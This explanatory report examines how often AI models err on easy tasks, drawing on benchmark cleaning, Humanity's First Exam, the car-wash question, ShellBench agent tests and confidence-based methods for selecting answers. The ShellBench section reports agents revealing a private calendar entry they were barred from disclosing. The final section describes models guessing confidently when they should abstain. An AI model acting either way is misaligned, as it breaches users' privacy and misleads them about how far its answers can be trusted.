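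The tolerable error rate depends on what the model saves and what an undetected error costs. If using the model saves 50p per question and an undetected error costs £100, the office breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%, and 600 answers without an error would show that the rate is below that. If an error costs £100,000, the break-even rate is five in a million and the test needs 600,000 answers without an error. An average cost can also hide a small chance of disaster. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

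Higher volume also requires a lower error rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that if aircraft are held to less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 still has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. A clerk who handles 50 sums a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes a mistake about once every 200 working days. A model with the same error rate that answers ten million questions a day makes 1,000 mistakes daily.

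A model's mistakes may also be less varied than people's. A thousand clerks have different weaknesses, so the others will usually get right a sum that one of them gets wrong. If a thousand offices use the same model and its errors are concentrated, they may all get the same sum wrong, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal the error. Matching the human error rate is therefore not enough when many people depend on one model.

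The tolerance also depends on how the model's answers are used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. Littlewood and Strigini, in their later review, treat the acceptable level of risk as a social and political decision. Tests can show whether a model meets a tolerance, but the people its errors would harm have a reasonable claim to help set that tolerance.

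## Errors on easy tasks in the models of 2025 and 2026

Many of the models in the 2024 *Nature* study failed on easy items often enough that the errors were obvious. By early 2025, leading models got about 95% of grade-school word problems right. Whether such problems were safe depended on whether the apparent errors in the other 5% were real mistakes or faults in the questions.

### Cleaning the old benchmarks

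Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" once scores level off near the top, and usually move on to a harder one. Most assumed that the remaining errors came from faults in the questions. Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption on 15 saturated benchmarks covering school mathematics, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and yes-or-no questions about photographs. They took between 109 and 600 questions from each, 3,662 in total.

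They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected wrong official answers and removed faulty questions, such as a problem about cows that starts with ten stalls and ends with twenty. They wrote new answers to every question about the photographs. They kept exactly 3,000 questions.

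| Set | Questions before and after cleaning | Average errors per model before and after | Share of errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (the faultiest of three sets) | 250, 164 | 56.2, 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP, simple word problems | 300, 273 | 18.8, 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 300, 274 | 10.1, 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd, working out what a pronoun refers to | 200, 195 | 16.6, 15.0 | 10% |

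Faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the 14 text benchmarks. But about half of the apparent errors on grade-school problems were real mistakes by the models, and so were nearly all of those on pronoun questions.

The cleaning could have missed some wrong official answers, because nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with the official answer. Such misses would hide model errors but not add false ones, since the researchers checked every error they counted. The cleaned sets may also be easier than everyday work, because the researchers removed ambiguous questions, which people often ask.

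### The errors that remained

Vendrow and colleagues ran 24 models on the cleaned sets in January 2025. Every model got at least one of the 274 grade-school problems and at least three of the 195 pronoun questions wrong. In one pronoun question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

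Some errors followed a pattern. After noticing a mistake on a question that asked which of two events happened second, the researchers generated many more questions of the same form. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time, sometimes after correctly working out the order. Other models had no trouble with the same wording.

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also sometimes rounded up when a division had no remainder. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 pupils, it correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738. It was more likely to make this error when the answer had few divisors, and it did so 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

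The errors about events are easier to exclude from a safe operating region than the division errors. A user who knows about the problem with events can stop asking those three models which of two things happened second. To avoid the division errors, the user would have to work out each answer first to know whether it was prime.

More capable models generally made fewer errors, but not consistently. OpenAI's o1, on its high reasoning setting, made no errors on ten of the 15 sets. The newer but smaller o3-mini, also on its high setting, made 35 errors on a reading-comprehension set of 164 questions, while o1 made five.

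### Three sets with almost no errors

Most models had perfect scores on each of the three simplest arithmetic sets.

| Set | Questions | Models with no errors, out of 24 | Errors by all 24 models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 150 | 19 | 6 |
| SingleEq | 100 | 22 | 2 |
| MultiArith | 171 | 16 | 9 |

Eleven models answered all 421 questions correctly. By the 3/*n* rule, each probably has an error rate below about 0.7% on similar problems.

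It is tempting to conclude that these eleven models are more reliable than the others, but the data don't support that. The 24 models together made 17 errors in 10,104 answers, or about one in 600. If every model had exactly that error rate, each would have this chance of a perfect score:

(1 − 17/10,104)^421 ≈ 0.49

About 12 of the 24 models would then have perfect scores by luck, and the actual number was 11. The results are therefore better evidence about the group than about any one model. An error rate of one in 600 would be too high for a payroll office but low enough for many other uses.

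These questions had been public since 2015 or 2016, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. They also don't cover all easy arithmetic. Bie and colleagues found that models released later in 2025 still made errors when adding two whole numbers.

### Humanity's First Exam

Models can do some very hard tasks but fail at others that seem trivial, an unevenness often called "jagged intelligence" or a "jagged frontier". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that looks for these failures on seemingly trivial tasks. Google DeepMind published the benchmark in November 2026, with 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

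The researchers drew up a list of skills from mistakes that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models were released. They then wrote new questions for each skill, so that models could not have seen them in training. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each made up of close variations on one seed prompt, to test whether a model that solves one version also solves the others.

They tested 18 models and scored them in three ways.

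| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts that are right | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4, which credits a model for succeeding at least once | 100% |
| Family pass^4, which requires every attempt at every version to be right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The gap between the last two measures was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison scored 18.6% on family pass^4. Such a model could look competent in a quick trial because it succeeds at least once on almost every kind of question.

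### Sixteen attempts

Family pass^4 covers 16 answers, from four attempts at each of four prompts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16 right is

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61

The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. If the errors were fully concentrated, with a model always failing on 3% of families and never on the rest, the score would be 97%.

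The number of errors per family shows the pattern more clearly. Each of the 136 families has 16 answers, for a total of 2,176, so a model that is wrong 3% of the time makes about 65 errors.

| | Families with at least one error | Errors in each of those families, on average |
|---|---|---|
| If errors were independent | 53 | 1.2 |
| Typical top-five model | 19 | 3.4 |

A typical top model therefore answers about 117 families without an error and gets three or four of the 16 answers wrong in each of the rest. In those families, it may always fail on one version of the question or sometimes fail on several. The top five models all had perfect scores on family pass@4, so none of them got every answer in a family wrong.

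This concentration helps people find a safe region if they can recognise the error-prone kinds of question beforehand. An office with a few recurring types of request could try each type 16 times and exclude any that produced an error. In the example above, this would exclude a family averaging 3.4 errors in 16 tries about 98% of the time. It would be much less likely to exclude a type with rare errors, since 16 correct answers only show that the error rate is probably below 17%.

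### Text and images

Excluding questions about images would remove most of the errors on the benchmark. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and users know when they are asking about an image. If the same share applies to a model that is wrong 3% of the time, the model makes visual errors on about 2.2% of all prompts and other errors on about 0.8%. If half the prompts were visual, the error rate would be roughly 4.4% on those and 1.6% on the rest, though the true split may be different.

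More reasoning also helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. This is plausible because a model can find an arithmetic slip by checking its work, but if it has misread a picture, it may keep reasoning from the wrong facts. Longer reasoning is therefore a more promising safeguard for written questions than for photographed receipts or charts.

The benchmark's standard for an easy task is fairly loose. Kelly and colleagues say that a majority of people can complete the tasks, and their reviewers checked that each seed needed only common sense or perception. Most people are expected to get even an item that scores 49 on the calibrated difficulty scale right. Some visual tasks require patience, and a person who lists the colours of letters in a hurry may well make a mistake.

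### Questions chosen because a model had failed

An obvious objection to these scores is that the researchers kept a seed prompt only if a model had already got it wrong. They tried each candidate four times on five models: GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite). One error in those 20 answers met this requirement. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and relatable and that a failure would look absurd.

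This rule strongly favours questions that models often get wrong. If each of the five models got a question wrong once in 1,000 attempts, the question would have only a 2% chance of qualifying. If just one model got it wrong half the time, the chance would be at least 94%. A 3% error rate on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that users get wrong answers to 3% of their simple questions.

The objection is correct, but the benchmark's errors still show that the models of late 2026 sometimes fail on elementary tasks. The concentration of these errors is also informative, although the selection of questions probably exaggerates it by favouring those with unusually high error rates.

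The best model answered more than nine in ten families without an error, even though each family came from a question that some model had failed. It would probably do better on ordinary elementary questions, but measuring how much better would require a random sample of what people ask.

Some of the selected questions may also have been hard only for the weaker models on the panel. For example, the larger models could have always correctly answered a question that Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, failed. Scores may also slightly favour models that were not on the panel, because the researchers did not select questions based on those models' errors.

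Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. Google also invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these questions could lower scores even if the models' everyday error rates stay the same or fall.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread online. The user says that they want to wash their car and that the car wash is 100 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that every major model tested recommended walking.

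In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked a wider range of models a version of the question with a distance of 50 metres. On a single try, 11 of the 53 answered "drive". He then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten attempts | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 1 to 8 | 15 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Ten right answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a model that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about one test out of 18. A right answer could also come from bad reasoning. On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose to drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It used the same argument in the next ten attempts and chose to walk every time.

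*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this kind of error salience bias. According to the paper, the question states the distance but not the need to bring the car, so models answer as if only the distance mattered. This fits the wrong answers Wunderlich collected, which mostly praised walking as efficient and good for the environment.

The question is not as clearly easy as it looks. Wunderlich's company, Opper, which sells access to AI models, had the polling firm Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. Only 71.5% chose to drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected, though some people may have clicked without thinking. As with the puzzle about the bat and ball, people would be expected to fail rarely, but they fail much more often. Users who judge by how hard a question seems would still trust a model with this one.

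Instructions given along with the question made a large difference. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions.

| Added to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A description of the model's role | 0% |
| Details about the user and the car | 30% |
| Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The details and the reasoning instructions | 95% |
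| All of the above | 100% |

The reasoning instructions made the model state the goal before it reached a conclusion, and Jo suggests this is why they worked better than extra facts. But the improvement mostly disappeared in longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer in all 100 trials with the reasoning instructions alone. When the same instructions were placed in two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. A company that tested the short prompt and then added its usual standing instructions could have gone from no observed errors to mostly wrong answers.

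Results from later models are mixed, and most are single answers. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 50 models*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, the wrong answer. GLM 5 was among the models that chose to walk, although it had been right eight times out of ten in Wunderlich's test. Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 1 models*. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, GPT-5.4 also chose to drive, while the much older GPT-4o chose to walk. Newer models may have seen the answer in training because the question was so widely shared, so a right answer is poor evidence that a model can handle other questions with an unstated requirement.

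### Everyday tasks for AI agents

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill, arranging an appointment and choosing a restaurant. They based the tasks on clusters of similar requests found among more than ten million user requests to personal AI assistants.

The researchers ran 12 models in up to five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. They used three levels of reasoning and ran each combination three times, for a total of 53,100 runs.

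| | One attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average over all combinations of model and harness | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's failures were partly concentrated on particular tasks, like the errors on Humanity's First Exam. On average, it succeeded in all three attempts on about 49% of tasks, failed all three on 25% and had mixed results on the other 26%. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on only 24% of tasks and failed all three on 5%.

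The failure rate on everyday errands was 37.5%, but "everyday" describes what people ask for, and many of these tasks are not easy. The user's request is short, with a median of 43 words, but the agent has to find the relevant facts among a median of 188 files, some of which are out of date or contradict each other. A person could probably do most of the tasks, but would need time and might miss something. The study doesn't report how often people fail them.

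The grading is also strict. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks graded by a language model have 5 to 13 criteria. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (over 98%), but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, their only mistake was failing to name the required files.

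Some of the recorded failures were grading errors. Koc and colleagues had people review a sample of the grader's decisions on individual criteria, and the reviewers agreed with only 64 of the 80 failures it had recorded. When the grader judged 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. A test with this much grading error can show large differences between models but cannot establish an error rate of 1% or lower.

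Other failures would have mattered to any user. In a task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, the agent was allowed to use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but not to reveal the entry in its reply. Of all the attempts that met every criterion for correct work, about 10% broke a safety criterion of this kind. A user who checked only whether the appointment suited them would not notice if the agent had disclosed the entry.

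Neither more reasoning nor a different harness reliably reduced errors. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 60.1% at the lowest reasoning level to 64.3% at the highest, while Gemini 4 Carbon's fell by about four points. Average scores were similar across harnesses, but GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.0% of attempts in OpenClaw and 53.2% in Claude Code. An error rate measured in one harness therefore may not apply in another, even with the same model and tasks.

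### The case for narrow safe ranges

The strongest evidence that a model can be trusted on some range of easy tasks comes from short written questions with one clear answer. On the 14 cleaned text benchmarks, o1 at its high reasoning setting made 13 errors in 2,752 answers, or about 0.5%. Allowing for chance, its true error rate on this mix of questions was probably below 0.8%. A user with similar questions who could accept one error in 100 could therefore have used the answers unchecked.

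This estimate includes the sets on which o1 did badly, so it doesn't depend on picking the best sets after seeing the results. Ten of the 13 errors were on the pronoun questions and one reading-comprehension set. On the remaining sets, o1 made three errors in 2,393 answers, or about one in 800. A narrower region that leaves out those two sets looks even safer, but confirming that would require new questions, because the results on the old ones are the reason for leaving them out.

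Models have improved since o1, and Humanity's First Exam suggests that their remaining errors on elementary tasks mostly involve images. The best models of late 2026 are very likely at least as accurate as o1 on ordinary grade-school problems. The claim that no safe range exists is therefore probably out of date for simple written arithmetic, given a fixed model version and a tolerance of 1%.

No range of easy tasks has yet been shown to be safe at a tolerance of one error in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 answers without an error, ten times the number of questions in all the cleaned benchmarks combined. For arithmetic, developers could reasonably be expected to run such a test, because it is cheap. A model that uses a calculator might well pass if it reads each request correctly.

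## Whether the model's own confidence can mark out a safe region

Users often can't tell which easy questions a model will get wrong. They can avoid asking about images, but they can't see that a division problem is riskier because its answer is prime. The model's confidence might help, because it can differ between two questions that look equally easy to a person. If most errors came with low confidence, users could accept the confident answers and check the rest.

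This would be a slightly different kind of safe region. Staff can use a rule based on the question to decide what to ask the model, but they may only be able to use a rule based on confidence to decide which answers to keep after it has done the work. That is fine for sums, but too late if an agent has already issued a refund.

### Calibration error and discrimination

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

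calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, here with confidence instead of difficulty as the predictor.

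A model can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. Subtracting 30 points from every confidence would ruin a model's calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. Ranking matters more for finding a safe region, because an office can correct poor calibration by checking a sample of answers. It might find, for example, that answers given 60% confidence are right 90% of the time. But this correction can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same confidence.

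### How good calibration can hide difficulty

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 80%. It gets 95% of the easy half of its questions right and 65% of the hard half. Its average accuracy is 80%, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is 15 points too low on the easy questions and 15 points too high on the hard ones. A second model has the same accuracy but gives 95% confidence on easy questions and 65% on hard ones.

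| | Always 80% | 95% on easy, 65% on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The two models have the same calibration error, but only the second model's confidence is useful for choosing answers. A user who keeps only the answers with 95% confidence cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, but can't tell from the model's confidence which of those answers are wrong.

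The first model's pattern resembles what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy, as it does for a model whose stated confidence is always 80%, so it doesn't require a special bias about difficulty.

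### Answering selectively

An office can turn confidence into a rule for accepting answers, a method called selective answering or selective classification:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the office's own work, and that nobody used to train or adjust the model.
2. Have the model answer them, and record a confidence score for each answer.
3. Find the lowest score above which the error rate meets the office's tolerance.
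4. In daily use, accept answers that score at least that much and send the rest to a person.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers without help. These invented results for 10,000 questions show the trade-off.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
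|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 5% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 180 | 2% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 70% | 35 | 0.5% | 0.66% |
| 95% | 40% | 4 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

An office that can tolerate a 1% error rate would choose the 90% threshold and have people handle the other 30% of questions. Because the office picked the threshold after seeing the results, it may look safe only by luck, so the office should measure the error rate again on new questions.

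Selective answering doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that errors are very rare. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 accepted answers without an error. If the confidence threshold accepts only 40% of answers, the office needs about 75,000 test questions.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across accepted answers. For the 90% threshold, we could be 95% confident that no more than 0.66% of accepted answers are wrong, as long as new questions come from the same source as the test questions. Suppose that 500 of the 7,000 accepted answers involve money in different formats, and that 30 of the 35 errors are among them. The error rate is then 6% on those questions and less than 0.1% on the others.

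Conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee for a set of answers. Suppose an office has 999 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It records the probability the model gave to the right option in each and finds the 50th lowest. For a new question, it keeps every option whose probability is at least that high. If the new question comes from the same source, the probability of its right option is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,000 values. It has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50, so the set contains the right option at least 95% of the time.

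This 95% is also an average over all questions, and it isn't guaranteed for those where only one option remains. If 80% of the sets contain a single option and all the failures are among them, 6.25% of those single answers are wrong. An office that acts only when one option remains must therefore measure the error rate for those cases separately.

### Agents' confidence in their own work

Rabanser and colleagues, whose reliability tests included 15 models from early 2024 to May 2026, also measured how well an agent's confidence predicted its success. After each task, they showed the agent a record of its work and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They told it to consider, among other things, any errors it had encountered and whether it had checked several sources. They chose this method because users of commercial models generally can't see the models' internal probabilities.

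One of the two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files or calculations. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The questions have three levels of difficulty, ranging from one or two steps at level 1 to six or more at level 3.

On average, both calibration and discrimination became modestly worse on harder GAIA questions, although models varied considerably. This doesn't establish a hard-easy effect, because calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It would also rise if an agent were overconfident at every level and more so on harder tasks. Across all GAIA levels combined, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, every model was severely overconfident.

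Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were generally better calibrated than older ones, but their confidence was not consistently better at distinguishing correct answers from errors. On GAIA, this discrimination had not clearly improved and was worse in some of the newest models.

Rabanser and colleagues also plotted how accuracy changed as they kept only the more confident answers. On GAIA, most models showed a modest gain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well. On τ-bench, this worked no better for most models than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than that, and only modestly.

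The τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 that earlier work had found to be faulty. This improved the calibration figures, since an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident when the official answer is wrong. With so few tasks, a small benefit from selecting tasks by confidence might not show in the curves, but they give an office no reason to rely on an agent's confidence in this kind of work.

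### Problems that models rated as easy

A confidence threshold can also stop working when the questions change. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem was posed with and without an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, giving 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded them against the correct answers.

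The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as models that don't.

In separate requests, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by each model's rating of the version without the passage.

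| Model's difficulty rating | Right without the passage | Right with it | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 18 | 26% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14 | 21% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10 | 17% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6 | 16% |

The models' ratings identified the hardest problems but didn't separate easy problems from moderately difficult ones. A user who accepted only answers to the problems rated easiest would have had an error rate of 33% without the passage and 51% with it. The ratings wouldn't have alerted the user to this increase, since models rated the problems slightly easier with the passage, by 0.18 points, though that difference could be due to chance.

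The evidence that the passage did most damage on easy-rated problems is weaker than it looks in the table. A model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it, and such cases made up 42% of the hardest-rated group but only 14% of the easiest-rated. With all cases included, the damage fell by 1.8 percentage points for each extra point of rated difficulty. After Akimitsu removed the cases that a model solved less than half the time without the passage, the decrease shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that a low difficulty rating gave no protection against the passage.

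These were difficulty ratings, so asking the model directly how confident it was in a finished answer might have worked better. The problems were also at graduate level, and "easy" meant only that a model had rated them easy. The experiment shows how unreliable such a rating can be, but it provides little evidence about the error rate on tasks that most people find easy.

Agreement between repeated answers, another common sign of confidence, would not have helped much here. For models without a reasoning mode, the passage made answers slightly more consistent across the five attempts while lowering accuracy by about 14 points. These models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, but the change was probably too small to be a useful warning. All requests used a temperature of zero, which limits variation, so agreement might be a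 more useful signal at a higher temperature.

### Predicting success from the question

Before a model runs, a separate program can try to predict whether the model will succeed. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, call such a program an assessor. They rank a benchmark's questions by the chance of success the assessor predicts, then find the largest share that a user could accept while keeping the error rate below a given tolerance. They call this share the predictably valid region.

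The measure depends on both the model and the assessor. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, but its region is empty. With a perfect assessor, a model that gets 75% of questions right would have a region covering at least 75% of questions at any tolerance, because the assessor could accept exactly the questions the model gets right. With an assessor that guesses at random, the same model would have almost no region at a tolerance of 10%.

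The researchers tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU-Pro, a collection of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They trained 12 simple assessors for each model on the wording of some of the questions and the model's results on them. The assessors then predicted the model's results on questions they had not seen.

Most pairs did only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs had sizeable regions at a tolerance of 20%, but that tolerance was not very demanding, because the best model already got 75% of the questions right. The regions shrank sharply at 10% and were close to zero below 5% for every assessor. They were also smaller when the researchers used the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning problems.

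The best pair depended on the tolerance. One pair could have the larger region at 20% and another at 10%, so an office should compare systems at the tolerance it needs.

These results show that the general content of a question was a poor guide to where these models failed, at least for simple assessors. Current models may still have safe regions. A model that gets 99% of an office's questions right meets a 5% tolerance without an assessor. Mistakes in the answer key can also make very low error rates impossible to reach, however good the assessor is.

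Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the answers whose correctness one of the best assessors predicted least accurately. For GPT-4o, the five wrong answers with the highest predicted chance of success were to short questions from several subjects, and many of the questions looked straightforward. The five right answers with the lowest predicted chance were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering.

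GPT-4o failed on these five short questions, although their wording made failure look unlikely. The researchers chose them because the assessor predicted success. If an assessor has learned that short, simple questions are usually safe, its most confident mistakes will tend to be on such questions. The five examples therefore can't show how often GPT-4o failed on short, simple questions.

### Reading the model's internal activity

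The model's internal activity may contain more information about whether it will succeed than the question alone does. As a model reads a question, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict success from the activations just before the model starts its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

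On the school competition problems described earlier, probes trained to predict human difficulty reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, while those trained to predict the model's success rate reached 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, the success-rate probes predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty scores did. A model's activations can therefore carry useful information about its errors, but that information is harder to extract than information about human difficulty.

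The probes worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at three levels of reasoning on several sets of math problems. They used the most common of five answers to each problem.

| Reasoning level | Accuracy | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of a more complex probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
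| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

More reasoning led to far fewer errors overall, but the remaining ones were harder to predict with the linear probe. A rough calculation suggests that keeping only the half of the answers with the highest probe scores would be no safer at the high reasoning level than at the low one. The error rate in that half would be about 4.5% at the low level and 5.1% at the high level, if the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width.

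On the same assumptions, however, the more complex probe would reduce the error rate in the better half to about 2.8% at the high level. Because it did worse than the linear probe at the medium level, it is unclear how dependable this improvement is. As models improve, they also make fewer errors, which leaves less data for training and testing a probe.

Probes also require access to a model's activations, which commercial services usually don't give customers. The companies that run the models could supply a probe's score with each answer, but users would still need to test the score on their own questions, because it can rank school mathematics problems well and fail on payroll queries.

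### Asking about effort as well as confidence

Other self-ratings may predict a model's errors better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate seven things from 1 to 10 after each answer. These included confidence, the effort the task took, the model's ability and its understanding. Others, such as how pleasant the task was, came from research on human emotion. The researchers treated the ratings only as possible predictors of failure and took no position on whether they reflected real self-knowledge.

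The models attempted 38 tasks in areas including coding, science, translation and reasoning about people. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Higher effort ratings were associated with wrong answers, and effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings. Ratings of pleasantness and similar qualities were of little use on their own.

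| | Easier set of tasks | Harder set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC gain from the best rating, commercial models | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| Average AUROC gain from the best rating, open models | 0.084 | 0.089 |

These gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers compared confidence with whichever of the seven ratings worked best for each model, and the best of several noisy measures usually looks better than it is. A user would have to choose a rating beforehand or train a program to combine them. Such programs did better than confidence alone, and the best method had average gains of 0.05 to 0.17, but averaging the seven ratings made predictions worse.

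The results also come from a mixture of very different tasks, which can inflate AUROC in the same way as for ADeLe's ratings. For someone with only easy questions, effort ratings help only if the model reports more effort on the few it gets wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort was most informative on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better when the model had to recall a fact. The model may not report more effort when it recalls a fact incorrectly.

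### Why models guess

Even if a model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is right, the model may still answer when it should abstain, because common tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare these tests to exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so a student who wants the highest score should never leave a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions could still favour a made-up answer over an honest refusal.

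This creates a poor incentive for developers. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses. The one that guesses will get some answers right by luck and rank higher on accuracy, but it will also give users more wrong answers. Such an incentive is consistent with the fall in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues found in models up to GPT-4. It's unclear how much of that fall was due to benchmark scores, since developers also train models to be helpful, and users may dislike refusals.

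Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, *t*, in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model earns the most points by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula) and 9 points for 90%. An office that can accept one error in 200 might set a target of 99.5%, with a penalty of 199 points. That is stricter than necessary, since the target applies to every answer, not just the average.

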